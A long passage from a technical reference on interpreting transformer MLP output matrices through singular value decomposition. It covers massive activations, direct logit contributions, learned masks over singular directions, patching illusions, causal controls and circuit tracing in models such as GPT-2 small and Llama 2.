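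*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that setting massive activations to zero badly degrades a model, but setting them to their average across samples makes a negligible difference. The model's performance therefore depends on these activations being present but very little on how they vary, so their high energy is not a sign that they carry much information.

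Since the vectors appear within one MLP layer and share a direction, the leading singular direction of that layer's $W_{\text{out}}$ is an obvious suspect. The available evidence traces them to a leading singular direction of the whole MLP, which is a different matrix. Wang and colleagues approximated the MLP in layer 2 of LLaMA2-7B by a single linear map,

$$F = W_{\text{out}}\,F_1\,F_0,$$

where $F_0$ holds the gains of the normalisation step and $F_1$ is the least-squares linear fit to the gated nonlinearity. They fed each right singular vector of $F$ into the real MLP, and only the leading one produced a very long output. First tokens had a large component along it, with a coefficient of about 1.5, while the same tokens in second position usually had a much smaller one. Removing that component before the MLP eliminated the long vectors but led to poor text.

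The leading left singular vector of the entire linearised layer, including attention and the identity path, was used to predict the output direction. It was 6.05 degrees from the observed direction in layer 2 and 2.93 degrees from it in layer 31, which removes the long vectors.

The leading direction of $F$ can differ from that of $W_{\text{out}}$ for the reason given in the previous subsection. The left singular vectors of $W_{\text{out}}F_1F_0$ are those of an activation-weighted $W_{\text{out}}$, with $C$ replaced by the second moments that the linear fit would produce from inputs spread equally in all directions. *House of Cards* (2024) also places the origin of the extreme values before $W_{\text{out}}$. Its traces of early-layer states show these values already in the hidden activations $h$, which suggests that the gate and up projections produce them.

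Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, give a more detailed mechanism that involves all three matrices. For the affected tokens in Llama 2 7B, the gate's nonlinearity acts almost like the identity, so coordinate $k$ of the write is approximately a quadratic function of the normalised input $x$:

$$y_k \approx x^{\top} S_k\, x, \qquad S_k = \tfrac{1}{2}(U_k + U_k^{\top}), \qquad U_k = \sum_i (W_{\text{out}})_{ki}\; g_i\, p_i^{\top},$$

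where $g_i$ and $p_i$ are the gate and up-projection weights of neuron $i$. In the few coordinates with massive activations, one eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ of $S_k$ is orders of magnitude larger than the rest, and all of these coordinates have nearly the same leading eigenvector $s$. The write there is therefore close to $(s \cdot x)^2$ times a fixed vector whose entries are the $\lambda_k$. This explains why the affected coordinates spike together in fixed proportions.

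The layer's output is effectively rank-one for these tokens, but the low rank belongs to the quadratic forms, not to $W_{\text{out}}$. Sun and colleagues did find anomalously large entries in $W_{\text{out}}$ for these coordinates. A large entry guarantees that $\sigma_1$ is at least as large, but not that the first write direction points the same way as the massive activation. Computing the angle between the two for layer 2 would show whether it does.

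### Energy and effect on the output

Activation weighting still treats every part of the MLP's output as equally useful to later layers. Xu found that small changes in the unembedding's weakest band can alter predictions disproportionately, which is a reason to doubt this assumption. Compression experiments test the assumption on whole networks.

Bini and colleagues compressed language models by projecting out part of each weight matrix. They chose the initial subspaces by activation-weighted SVD and set each matrix's rank according to how much truncating it alone changed the model's predictions. They then trained only the subspaces to match the original model's predictions, keeping the weights and ranks fixed. For $W_{\text{out}}$ the projection acts on the residual-stream side, so the initial version is the optimal weighted truncation derived above, and training changes only which write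 directions remain. The table gives perplexity on WikiText-2.

| Share of linear-layer weights removed | Llama-2-7B, initial subspaces | Llama-2-7B, trained subspaces | Qwen3-4B, initial subspaces | Qwen3-4B, trained subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 5.5 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 30% | 9.4 | 6.6 | 16.8 | 9.1 |
| 50% | 29.8 | 8.0 | 43.5 | 11.4 |
| 70% | 222.8 | 10.9 | 1,274 | 16.2 |

At equal rank, the subspaces that best preserve each layer's writes are far from the ones that best preserve the model's predictions. In Llama-2-7B, training changed the projectors' effect on the first singular direction of the original weights more than on any other. Outside the query, key and value matrices, the trained projectors removed more of that direction and kept more of the directions with small singular values, most visibly in $W_{\text{out}}$. Like the Pythia removals, this result is evidence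 that the order of the singular values is a poor guide to importance, but here the evidence also covers the largest singular values.

Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about any single $W_{\text{out}}$. Bini and colleagues trained all the projectors together, so one layer's subspace can compensate for errors in another's, and a direction missing from the compressed model may still matter in the original. They also measured perplexity on text from the same collection they used for training. When they trained on instruction data instead, removing 70 percent of the weights lowered Llama-2-7B's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 56.9 to 42.2 percent.

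In an informal test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the experimenter recorded 2,272 writes to the residual stream during one short passage, took their SVD, and restricted the model's writes to the leading directions. Two directions were much stronger than all the others, but the model needed 1,886 to assign its own passage the original probability. With intermediate numbers of directions the writes grew explosively, perhaps because the restriction had removed weaker signals that normally limit them. The test illustrates the danger of judging rank by energy, but it doesn't measure the rank of MLP writes, because a coding error limited the SVD to attention outputs.

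Energy can also overstate the rank that a computation needs. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) trained linear maps that translate GPT-2 small's intermediate activations into its final predictions. Each map is the identity plus a learned 768 by 768 matrix. The best rank-64 approximation of that learned matrix kept only 59 percent of its energy, and replacing the matrix with it raised the final-layer prediction error by 54 percent. But a map trained at rank 64 from the start had an error within 7 percent of the full-rank version's.

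The two maps can differ greatly as matrices and still give similar predictions, because they need to agree only on activations the model produces, and only in ways that affect the output. These translation maps are not MLP weights, but the same reasoning applies to $W_{\text{out}}$. Truncating a trained output matrix tests only whether a low-rank part of that matrix is sufficient. Even if the truncated matrix performs poorly, a different low-rank matrix could replace the original.

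## Testing whether singular directions cause a behaviour

A singular direction can have a readable token list, a large singular value and strong activations on real text without contributing to the behaviour an analyst wants to explain. Millidge and Black's deletion test covered one concept in one attention head. Later researchers score many directions at once, either by calculating what each adds to the logits or by altering them and running the rest of the model.

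### Direct contribution to a logit difference

Suppose the behaviour is a choice between two tokens, and let $q$ be the logit-difference direction, the difference between their unembedding rows. Because the layer's write is a sum of singular terms, its effect on the logit difference splits into one number per term:

$$q \cdot (W_{\text{out}}\,h) = \sum_i c_i, \qquad c_i = \sigma_i\,(v_i \cdot h)\,(q \cdot u_i).$$

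The number $c_i$ is the direct contribution of term $i$ on that input. It depends on the term's strength, how much the input activates the trigger direction, and how far the write direction points towards one token rather than the other. The singular value measures only the strength. In a real model, the final normalisation also divides every $c_i$ by a common scale, which analysts usually fix at its value in the unmodified run.

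The toy matrix from the earlier sections shows how the factors interact. With the unembedding rows $(1,-1)$ for "fire" and $(-1,1)$ for "ice", $q$ is $(2,-2)$. If $h = (1,0)$, the layer writes $(10,2)$ and raises the logit difference by 16. The first singular term writes $(6,6)$, which doesn't change the difference, so all 16 comes from the second term, $(4,-4)$, even though its singular value is half as large. If $h = (3,4)$, the second trigger direction is inactive and both terms contribute zero.

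For the last MLP layer, $c_i$ is also the causal effect of removing term $i$, as long as the normalisation scale stays fixed. In earlier layers the two can differ, because later layers respond to what the term writes. For example, the toy model could have a later component that reads the stream along $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ and writes half of what it reads along $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$. When the first term writes $(6,6)$, this component would write $(3,-3)$, which raises the logit difference by 12. Removing the first term would then lower the difference from 28 to 16, even though its direct contribution is zero.

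A direct contribution can also overstate a term's effect. If a later layer writes the negative of the term, the direct contribution is large but the total effect is close to zero. In the first six layers of Gemma-2-2B, direct contributions should be about as unreliable as the token lists that Manvi and Tajreen tested there, because both depend on the unembedding. Direct contributions also leave out most of what entropy neurons do.

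Backpropagating the logit difference from the output to the layer's write gives a gradient $g$ that approximately accounts for the later layers. Replacing $q$ with $g$ in the formula gives a first-order estimate of the term's total effect. In the toy model, $g$ is $(3,-1)$ and its dot product with $(6,6)$ is 12, which is exactly correct because the added component is linear. In a real network, removing a term can push a later neuron across its threshold, which a gradient computed at the original activations does not reflect.

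The reliable way to measure a direction's effect is to subtract its term from the layer's output and run the remaining layers. GPT-2 small has 768 write directions in each of its 12 MLP layers, so testing them one at a time takes 9,216 runs per prompt. Direct contributions and gradients are therefore useful for choosing which directions to test.

### Detector-effector units

*SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, by Min Xue and Artur Andrzejak, presents a framework centred on the contributions of single terms. The abstract describes decomposing the MLP's weight matrices into rank-one "detector-effector units". In each unit, one singular vector detects an input pattern and thereby controls how strongly the paired vector, which carries the output's meaning, contributes. For $W_{\text{out}}$, the two vectors correspond to the trigger and write directions.

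A procedure called Subspace Contribution Analysis then quantifies each unit's "direct causal contribution" to a prediction. Xue and Andrzejak tested it on the GPT-2 family. According to the abstract, it finds the dominant pathways orders of magnitude faster than methods that train a substitute for the network, such as sparse autoencoders or cross-layer transcoders (sparse models trained to reproduce the outputs of MLP layers), but the abstract gives no figures for speed or accuracy. If "direct" has its usual meaning, the scores have the limitation described above.

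Xue and Andrzejak also present fidelity to the original weights as an advantage over trained substitutes. An SVD does reproduce the matrix exactly, but so does any orthonormal basis $e_1, \dots, e_m$ of the hidden activations:

$$W_{\text{out}} = \sum_i (W_{\text{out}}\,e_i)\,e_i^{\top}.$$

Exact reconstruction shows that the analyst has left nothing out, but it gives no reason to prefer singular directions to single neurons (the standard basis) or to a random rotation of them, because those bases also reconstruct exactly. A useful comparison would count how many units each basis needs to account for the same behaviour.

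### Learning a mask over singular directions

In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) used an optimiser to select the directions. They gave every singular direction in every attention head and MLP layer of GPT-2 small a mask value between 0 and 1, then searched for the sparsest set of masks that preserved the model's predictions on a task.

The procedure begins by folding each bias into its matrix. For the MLP output, in this reference's column convention, the result is

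$$\widehat{W} = \begin{pmatrix} b_{\text{out}} & W_{\text{out}} \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat{h} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ h \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \widehat{W}\hat{h} = W_{\text{out}}\,h + b_{\text{out}}.$$

The SVD of $\widehat{W}$ covers the bias as well as the weights, which has a small drawback. Since $\widehat{W}\widehat{W}^{\top} = W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{out}}^{\top} + b_{\text{out}}b_{\text{out}}^{\top}$, a bias vector with a large norm shifts the leading write directions towards its own direction, so they are no longer the singular directions of $W_{\text{out}}$ alone.

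The masks do not simply switch directions off. Each prompt has a corrupted partner, a slightly altered version with a different answer, and a masked direction receives its coefficient from the partner. With $\hat{h}'$ for the corrupted activations, the layer writes

$$\sum_k \sigma_k \Big[ m_k\,(v_k \cdot \hat{h}) + (1 - m_k)\,(v_k \cdot \hat{h}') \Big]\, u_k .$$

A mask of 1 keeps the direction's normal coefficient, and a mask of 0 replaces it with the corrupted one. This replacement keeps the inputs to later layers close to those in training. For the matrices that compute attention scores, Ahmad and colleagues instead scale the directions without mixing in corrupted coefficients, because two sets of similarity scores inside one softmax would interfere with each other.

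With the model's weights frozen, gradient descent adjusts the masks to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{KL}\big[\,p(y \mid x)\;\|\;p_m(y \mid x)\,\big] + \lambda \sum_k m_k .$$

The first part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the masked model's predictions $p_m$ are from the original predictions $p$. The second is an L1 penalty that pushes masks towards zero. Ahmad and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.00015.

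The tests used three tasks that circuit researchers had already studied in this model. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model completes a sentence that introduces two people, repeats one name as the giver of something, and stops where the other name should follow. In the greater-than task, it completes the end year of an event with a year after the start year. In the gender-pronoun task, it completes a tag question about a named person with "he" or "she".

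| Task | Directions masked | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked / original | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 91.3% | 0.21 | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Greater-than | 95.2% | 0.23 | not applicable | 0.33 |
| Gender pronoun | 96.8% | 0.13 | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.86 |

A KL divergence of 0.21 means that the masked model gives about 19 percent less probability than the original model, on a geometric average, to tokens drawn from the original model's predictions. Exact match appears to be the share of prompts on which the two models choose the same token. The low exact match of 0.33 for greater-than may be less serious than it looks, because many end years are correct and a small shift can change which of them ranks first. The table doesn't report the total probability on valid years, which would settle this.

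The percentages also correspond to large numbers of directions. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads with about 129 usable directions each, and 12 MLP layers with about 1,537 each across their input and output matrices. That makes roughly 37,000 directions, which is consistent with the ratio between the paper's two sparsity figures. The IOI mask therefore leaves about 3,200 directions active, and the gender-pronoun mask about 1,200. Ahmad and colleagues count a direction as active if its mask value exceeds 0.01.

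The results table does not list the MLP output matrices separately, but these totals set a minimum for the share of their directions with a mask near zero. The matrices contain about 9,200 of the directions. Even if all 3,200 active directions in the IOI mask were among these, at least 65 percent would still have a mask near zero. For gender pronouns, the minimum is about 87 percent.

### What a masked direction still does

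The sparsity figures describe differences between two prompts. If a direction has the same coefficient on the clean and corrupted prompts, masking it changes nothing, so the penalty drives its mask to zero even if the model depends on it. The masked network still receives everything the two prompts share, which could include the sentence's syntax and the fact that a name should come next. The experiment therefore shows that about 9 percent of directions carry most of the difference between paired IOI prompts, but not that GPT-2 could do the task with the other 91 percent deleted.

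In the gender-pronoun task, the leading output direction of attention head 7 in layer 11 has a mask of only 0.000013, although its singular value of 22.1 and its top tokens, which include "herself", "her" and "She", both suggest that it is important. The mask is small because the direction's average coefficient is nearly the same on masculine prompts (0.755) and feminine ones (0.774), so the head writes strongly towards feminine pronouns in both cases. A direction in layer 10 with less than half the singular value has a mask of 1, and its average coefficient changes from −0.27 on masculine prompts to 0.65 on feminine ones.

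Ahmad and colleagues state that their learned masks reach a much lower KL divergence than random masks or masks that keep the largest singular directions, but they give no numbers for that comparison in the main text. They acknowledge that masks on fixed singular vectors can select only along those axes, and that preserving the output does not establish each direction's causal role. If two directions have the same effect on the output, an L1 penalty can also lead the optimiser to keep one and drop the other, so a mask of zero is weak evidence that the model normally ignores a direction.

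The paper interprets individual directions in detail only for attention heads. In head 6 of layer 9, one direction of the query-key matrix separates names (average score 3.5) from actions (average score −4.4), and another gives high scores to names in general. For the MLP input and output matrices, the appendix shows the IOI masks by layer but doesn't explain what individual directions do.

### Flipping a pronoun at the last step

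Ahmad and colleagues also tested the attention directions by intervening on them. They measured the average coefficient of each gender-related direction separately on masculine and feminine prompts. They then replaced the coefficient on each prompt with the average for the other gender and added the resulting change to the final residual stream. They repeated this with the change multiplied by factors of up to 20.

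| Multiplier | "He" predictions that became "she" | "She" predictions that became "he" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.5% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 100% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

Only the first row uses coefficients of natural size. On masculine prompts, the change usually reversed the answer, and the average logit difference moved from 2.53 in favour of the right pronoun to 1.10 against it. On feminine prompts, the difference fell from 2.84 to 1.01, still in favour of the right pronoun, and the answer almost never changed. The selected directions account for more of the decision on masculine prompts than on feminine ones.

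The algebra almost guarantees the perfect scores at higher multipliers. Adding a vector to the final stream shifts each logit in proportion to that vector's dot product with the token's unembedding row. Any vector that points even slightly towards "she" and away from "he" will therefore reverse the prediction if the multiplier is large enough, whether or not the model uses that vector. Because the change enters after the last layer, the intervention measures direct contributions and cannot show how later layers would have responded to a change in the head's output.

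### Subspaces from gradients

In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) start from gradients and search for components without corrupted prompts, because the circuit a patching method finds often depends on how the researcher designed the corruption. Their method, Spectral Circuit Analysis, has little in common with Xue and Andrzejak's Subspace Contribution Analysis, although both are abbreviated SCA.

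For a single prompt, the gradient of the loss with respect to the MLP output matrix is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{\text{out}}} = \sum_t g_t\, h_t^{\top},$$

where $t$ runs over token positions and $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's write at position $t$. It pairs the hidden activations that occurred with the directions in which a different write would have changed the loss, including through later layers. An SVD of such gradients depends on the task. An SVD of $W_{\text{out}}$ does not.

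Zhang and colleagues took 100 examples of each task, each in five paraphrases, and averaged the gradients over the paraphrases so that features of the wording would tend to cancel. They stacked the 100 averages separately for the attention and MLP parts of each layer, took the SVD of each stack, and kept enough singular directions to capture 95 percent of the energy. They then scored each unit, which is either an attention head or one of the two MLP matrices in a layer. GPT-2 small has 168 such units. A unit's score is its share of the kept directions per parameter, multiplied by how consistently the gradients of its block point the same way across examples.

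The ranking was tested by patching attention heads in order of importance and measuring how quickly the behaviour changed. On six tasks, the method performed about as well as attribution patching, which estimates the effect of a patch from gradients and needs matched pairs of prompts. For indirect object identification (IOI), all ten of its top-ranked heads belong to the 26-head circuit that earlier researchers mapped by hand. This test left out the MLP units, so it does not show whether the method ranks output matrices correctly.

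A second experiment, by Zhang and colleagues, comes closer to testing subspaces. They chose small sets of units, restricted the residual stream to each set's subspace, and measured the lift (the average gain in the target token's logit difference) on all twelve tasks.

| Set of units | Size | Lift on the intended tasks | Largest effect on another task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | 9 | 0.86 to 4.51 | none: all 12 intended |
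| Number comparison | 2 | 0.32 and 0.40 | −0.50 (IOI) |
| Subject-verb agreement | 2 | 0.53 to 0.80 | 2.20 (gender bias) |
| Country facts | 1 | 0.59 and 0.82 | −0.11 (person-pronoun) |
| IOI | 6 | 0.67 | −0.53 (coloured objects) |

The control was random sets of the same size. Each lift is reported as a z-score, the number of standard deviations between it and the random average. A separate random set of 22 units lowered the logit difference on eleven of the twelve tasks, so not every subspace produces a positive lift.

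The z-scores make the effects look larger than they are. For the two number-comparison heads, a lift of 0.32 has a z-score of 79.5. If the random sets had an average lift near zero, their standard deviation was only about 0.004, so a random pair of units does almost nothing and even a small lift would get a high z-score. Matching sets by size also doesn't match them by output strength, so two heads with unusually strong outputs could stand out from random pairs without any special connection to the task.

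The sets are less specific than Zhang and colleagues claim. They write that the number-comparison heads have absolute z-scores below 1 on the other ten tasks, but their table marks the effect of −0.50 on IOI as having an absolute z-score of at least 5. The subject-verb set has its largest lift on gender bias, a task outside its own family. The country unit is much more selective. All the units named in the paper's findings are attention heads, so the claim that MLP output matrices contain causal subspaces still needs separate evidence.

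### How patching a direction can mislead

Patching the activations of an MLP layer along a chosen direction looks like the natural way to obtain that evidence. If $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the hidden activations on two prompts and $v$ is a unit vector, patching from A into B gives

$$h_B^{\text{patched}} = h_B + \big(v \cdot (h_A - h_B)\big)\,v .$$

Makelov and colleagues showed that the model's answer on B can move towards its answer on A even when $v$ does not carry the information that distinguishes the prompts.

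For example, a layer might have two hidden activations and an output matrix that maps the first to zero and the second to a nonzero vector. Suppose the activations are $(1,0)$ on prompt A and $(-1,0)$ on prompt B. The first activation distinguishes the prompts, but the layer's output is zero on both because the matrix removes the first activation and the second is zero.

The activations of A and B have coefficients $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $-1/\sqrt{2}$ along $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, so patching from A into B along $v$ adds $\sqrt{2}\,v = (1,1)$ to $(-1,0)$. The result is $(0,1)$, and the layer now writes one unit. Patching along either axis, or replacing the whole activation, would leave the output at zero.

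The direction $v$ combines a causally disconnected part, which supplies the difference between the prompts, with a dormant part, which turns that difference into a write to the residual stream. The patch therefore changes the output through a pathway the model was not using. Makelov and colleagues proved that, under these assumptions, the most effective illusory direction weights the two parts equally.

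### The illusion in an MLP layer of GPT-2 small

They looked for the effect in the IOI task. Earlier circuit analysis had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to copy the other name. The layer-8 MLP lies between the two groups and had shown no significant contribution.

Makelov and colleagues chose directions with distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find the direction whose patch changes the model's answers most in the intended way. They ran it on the hidden activations of the layer-8 MLP and, separately, on the residual stream after layer 8, always at the last token. The test prompts used names, objects, places and sentence templates that did not occur in training. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference in favour of the right name,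 as a share of its original value.

| Patch | Reduction in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer-8 MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its part that $W_{\text{out}}$ can write | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its part in the null space of $W_{\text{out}}$ | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
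| Its part that the name-copying heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Makelov and colleagues found that patching one MLP direction removed nearly half of the model's preference, whereas patching the entire MLP activation slightly increased it. Most of the direction's effect disappeared when they removed the part that $W_{\text{out}}$ maps to zero, although that part cannot influence the output by itself. The direction's two parts had lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal split that the theory predicts. The illusion was slightly stronger when they patched 100-dimensional subspaces.

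The effect of the residual stream direction, by contrast, survived the removal of the part that the name-copying heads ignore. The direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the one to which those heads' attention is most sensitive, whereas random vectors in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.03. The residual stream is also a safer place to search because every earlier write at that position passes through it, so no signal can bypass the patch.

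Such illusions are likely because $W_{\text{out}}$ has full rank. A full-rank output matrix can write along any residual stream direction, including a direction $r$ along which later heads read a feature, so the hidden pattern $W_{\text{out}}^{+}\,r$ provides the dormant part. The disconnected part comes from activations in the null space. Makelov and colleagues argue that these will usually still separate prompts with the feature from prompts without it, because the MLP computed them from a residual stream that contains the feature.

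The argument does not depend on what the layer has learned. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect after they replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices. They also found the same pattern in factual recall. Learned directions in MLP layers changed which fact GPT2-XL produced, but the part of each direction that $W_{\text{out}}$ can write did not.

### Whether singular directions avoid the problem

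Trigger directions with nonzero singular values are orthogonal to the null space of $W_{\text{out}}$. Patching along $v_i$ therefore changes the layer's output by exactly $\sigma_i\,\big(v_i \cdot (h_A - h_B)\big)\,u_i$, which is the difference in the $i$-th term between the two prompts. The same holds after projection onto a chosen subspace, because the rows of $Q^{\top}W_{\text{out}}$ are combinations of the rows of $W_{\text{out}}$. These directions are therefore not subject to the form of the illusion that Makelov and colleagues found in the hidden activations.

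Patching a single term can also produce a misleading effect downstream of the layer. Suppose the layer's writes on two prompts differ by $(2,0)$, and the task-relevant component reads only the second coordinate, so the difference has no effect on it. If the write directions are $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$, the first term differs by $(1,1)$ and the second by $(1,-1)$. Patching only the first term changes what the component reads by 1, but in an ordinary run the second term cancels this change. An analyst can detect the problem by also patching the layer's whole write and checking whether the single term's effect depends on leaving the other terms unpatched.

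### Objections and the reply

The word "illusion" may not fit the last example, since one could say that both terms carry the feature and cancel. Makelov and colleagues considered the same reading of their own result, in which the layer-8 MLP contains two subspaces with opposite effects, but thought it unlikely for two reasons. First, features that are individually strong but cancel almost exactly should be rare. Second, by their argument, an illusory direction should exist in nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components. It would be surprising if all those layers took part in the task, because known circuits use few components.

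They also conceded that whether the direction counts as illusory depends on the choice of coordinates. In a small linear network they built to illustrate the effect, rotating the hidden units turns the illusory direction into the one that faithfully carries the signal. In GPT-2, the equivalent rotation would have to mix the MLP's hidden activations with the residual stream, so calling the direction illusory assumes that MLP layers and attention heads are meaningful units of explanation.

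In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues, some of whom had developed distributed alignment search, argued that the definition of an illusion also covers explanations most people would accept. They also argued that the illusions found in practice resulted from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions.

A small change to the two-activation example supports the objection to the definition. Suppose the activations on the two prompts differ by $(3,1)$, with the first coordinate still in the null space. The layer now uses the feature, since its write differs by 1 between the prompts. Patching along $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ changes the write by 2, twice the real difference, and a search for the largest effect would find a similar direction. Half of the measured effect comes from the null space, although the feature is real. A large null-space component therefore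 shows that a patch exaggerates the layer's role, but not whether that role is zero.

Patching the learned direction, its writable part and the whole layer in turn distinguishes the cases. These patches change the write by 2, 1 and 1 in this example, and by 1, 0 and 0 in the original example. The layer-8 results of 46.7, 13.5 and −8 percent are closer to the original example, and overfitting is an unlikely explanation for them because the test set uses new names and templates. The reply weakens the case for the general label, but it does not establish that this MLP direction carries the position signal in normal operation.

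### Controls for a causal claim

Removing a random direction is a weak control for removing a leading singular direction, because the leading direction may hold many times more of a write's squared length. Removing it will usually do more damage even if it has nothing to do with the task. A fairer control has the same average squared write on the test prompts, $\sigma_i^2\,\mathbb{E}[(v_i \cdot h)^2]$. The analyst can choose random combinations of the layer's write directions that match this value, or scale each random change to the length of the real one. Random directions in the hidden activations are an even weaker control, because about three quarters of their squared length falls in the null space of $W_{\text{out}}$.

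**Held-out prompts.** If none of the 9,216 directions had any effect, about 92 would still pass a significance test at the 1 percent level by chance, so the analyst should select directions on one set of prompts and report their effects on another. The second set should use different names and wording, not just new prompts from the same template, because Makelov and colleagues found that distributed alignment search overfits when the training prompts contain only a few names.

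**Necessity and sufficiency.** A test of necessity replaces only the candidate's coefficient with its value on a corrupted prompt and leaves the rest of the model alone. For sufficiency, the analyst keeps the candidate's normal coefficient and corrupts everything else. Let $M$ be the logit difference in each run:

$$N = \frac{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{candidate corrupted}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}, \qquad S = \frac{M_{\text{only candidate clean}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

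Sufficiency $S$ and necessity $N$ are both near 1 for a direction that carries the whole behaviour alone, but one can be high while the other is low. If two layers each write enough to raise the logit difference by 4, and a later component caps their combined effect at 4, then each layer has $S = 1$ and $N = 0$. The masks learned by Ahmad and colleagues test whether thousands of directions are jointly sufficient, not whether any one of them is necessary.

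Removing a singular direction may have little effect even if the model normally uses it, because later components can compensate. The indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, for instance, includes backup heads that can take over copying names when the usual heads are removed. To detect compensation, the analyst removes the direction twice, once with all later layers held at their original activations and once with those layers recomputed. If the logit difference falls by 3 in the first run and by 1 in the second, later layers have made up for 2 of the 3 units. Removing the backup components along with the direction should then restore the larger drop.

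## Tracing a write direction through a circuit

Removing a write direction can change a behaviour without showing how the direction produced it. The direction might affect the logits directly, through one attention head, or through hundreds of later neurons. To claim that it belongs to a circuit, an analyst has to trace back from the trigger direction $v$ to the inputs that make $v \cdot h$ large, and forward from the write direction $u$ to the later components that read it.

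### The tracing procedure

For a single term $\sigma\,u v^{\top}$ of the output matrix, the trace has four steps.

1. Record $v \cdot h$ on a broad sample of text and read examples from the whole range, including the negative end. The strongest examples alone can suggest a theme that disappears at moderate values.
2. Split $v \cdot h$ into the contributions of individual neurons, and trace those neurons' inputs to earlier writes.
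3. Find the later attention heads, neurons or unembedding rows that respond to $u$.
4. Cut the link between the term and one reader, and measure the behaviour.

Cutting a link is more selective than removing the term. Suppose a reader normally receives the stream $x$. The analyst gives it

$$x - \sigma\,(v \cdot h)\,u + \sigma\,(v \cdot h')\,u,$$

where $h'$ comes from a corrupted prompt, while every other component still receives $x$. If the behaviour changes as much as it does when the analyst corrupts the term for all readers, the effect runs through this one.

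In the previous section's toy model with a later component, removing the first singular term lowered the logit difference from 28 to 16. Removing it only from that component's input also lowered the difference to 16, so the whole effect passes through that component. This causal claim needs the same controls as others, including held-out prompts and checks against misleading patches.

### From the trigger direction back to the input

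Every hidden activation that a trigger direction combines comes from behind a nonlinearity. In a standard MLP layer,

$$v \cdot h = \sum_{j=1}^{m} v_j h_j = \sum_{j=1}^{m} v_j\, f(a_j \cdot x + b_j),$$

where $a_j$ holds neuron $j$'s input weights and $b_j$ is its bias. No single direction in the stream reproduces this sum on all inputs.

Suppose the toy layer's first neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1)$ and its second computes $\text{ReLU}(x_2)$. The second trigger direction is $(4,-3)/5$, so $v \cdot h = 0.8\,h_1 - 0.6\,h_2$. The input $(1,0)$ gives 0.8, but $(-1,0)$ gives 0 because both ReLUs output zero. The dot product with a fixed input direction would change sign and give −0.8, so no fixed input direction can reproduce $v \cdot h$.

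**Attribution to neurons** assigns neuron $j$ the contribution $v_j h_j$, and these contributions add up exactly to $v^\top h$. It works well when a few neurons dominate. If $v$ is spread evenly over the 3,072 neurons of a GPT-2 small layer, each entry has a magnitude of about 0.018, and the analyst gets thousands of small contributions. Large contributions can also cancel. With $h = (3,4)$, the two toy neurons contribute 2.4 and −2.4, so the term writes nothing. Comparing contributions between two matched prompts removes neurons that are active on both, but the analyst must still explain why the remaining neurons fired, and one neuron may respond to several unrelated patterns.

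**A local linear approximation** goes one step further back. The gradient of $v \cdot h$ with respect to the layer's input is

$$\ell(x) = \sum_j v_j\, f'(a_j \cdot x + b_j)\, a_j ,$$

a direction in the stream that depends on the current input. With ReLU, $v \cdot h$ equals $\ell(x) \cdot x$ plus the weighted biases of the active neurons, with no error at that input. Since $x$ is a sum of earlier writes, $\ell(x) \cdot x$ splits into one number per earlier head or MLP layer, provided the analyst holds the normalisation's scale fixed.

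The approximation fails when an input moves far enough to switch a neuron on or off. At $x = (1,-1)$ the second toy neuron is inactive, so the gradient with respect to $x_2$ is zero. But raising $x_2$ by 3 activates the neuron and changes $v \cdot h$ from 0.8 to −0.4.

Gated layers add another problem because their hidden activations are products, $h_j = \text{Swish}(g_j \cdot x)\,(p_j \cdot x)$. Where Swish is close to the identity, $h_j$ is approximately quadratic in $x$, so multiplying its gradient by $x$ gives about twice its true value. Freezing each gate at its current value $s_j$ makes the split exact, $v \cdot h = \big(\sum_j v_j s_j p_j\big) \cdot x$, but leaves out why the gates were open, which may be the most interesting part. Methods that replace the whole MLP layer with simpler units, such as transcoders, include the nonlinearity instead of approximating it.

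### Virtual weights and composition scores

Downstream the algebra is simpler. Let $R$ be a matrix that a later component applies to the stream. The product $R\,W_{\text{out}}$ contains the virtual weights between the MLP layer's neurons and that component, and for one singular term it reduces to

$$R\,(\sigma\,u v^{\top})\,h = \sigma\,(v \cdot h)\,R u .$$

The component receives the vector $Ru$ per unit of write. For a later MLP layer, $R$ is $W_{\text{in}}$ (or the gate and up projections), and for the output it is $W_U$. An attention head can read $u$ through its queries, keys and values. The queries use what the MLP wrote at the current position, while the keys and values use what it wrote at the positions the head attends to.

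Elhage and colleagues introduced a composition score that summarises such a product in one number:

$$S(R, W) = \frac{\|R\,W\|}{\|R\|\,\|W\|},$$

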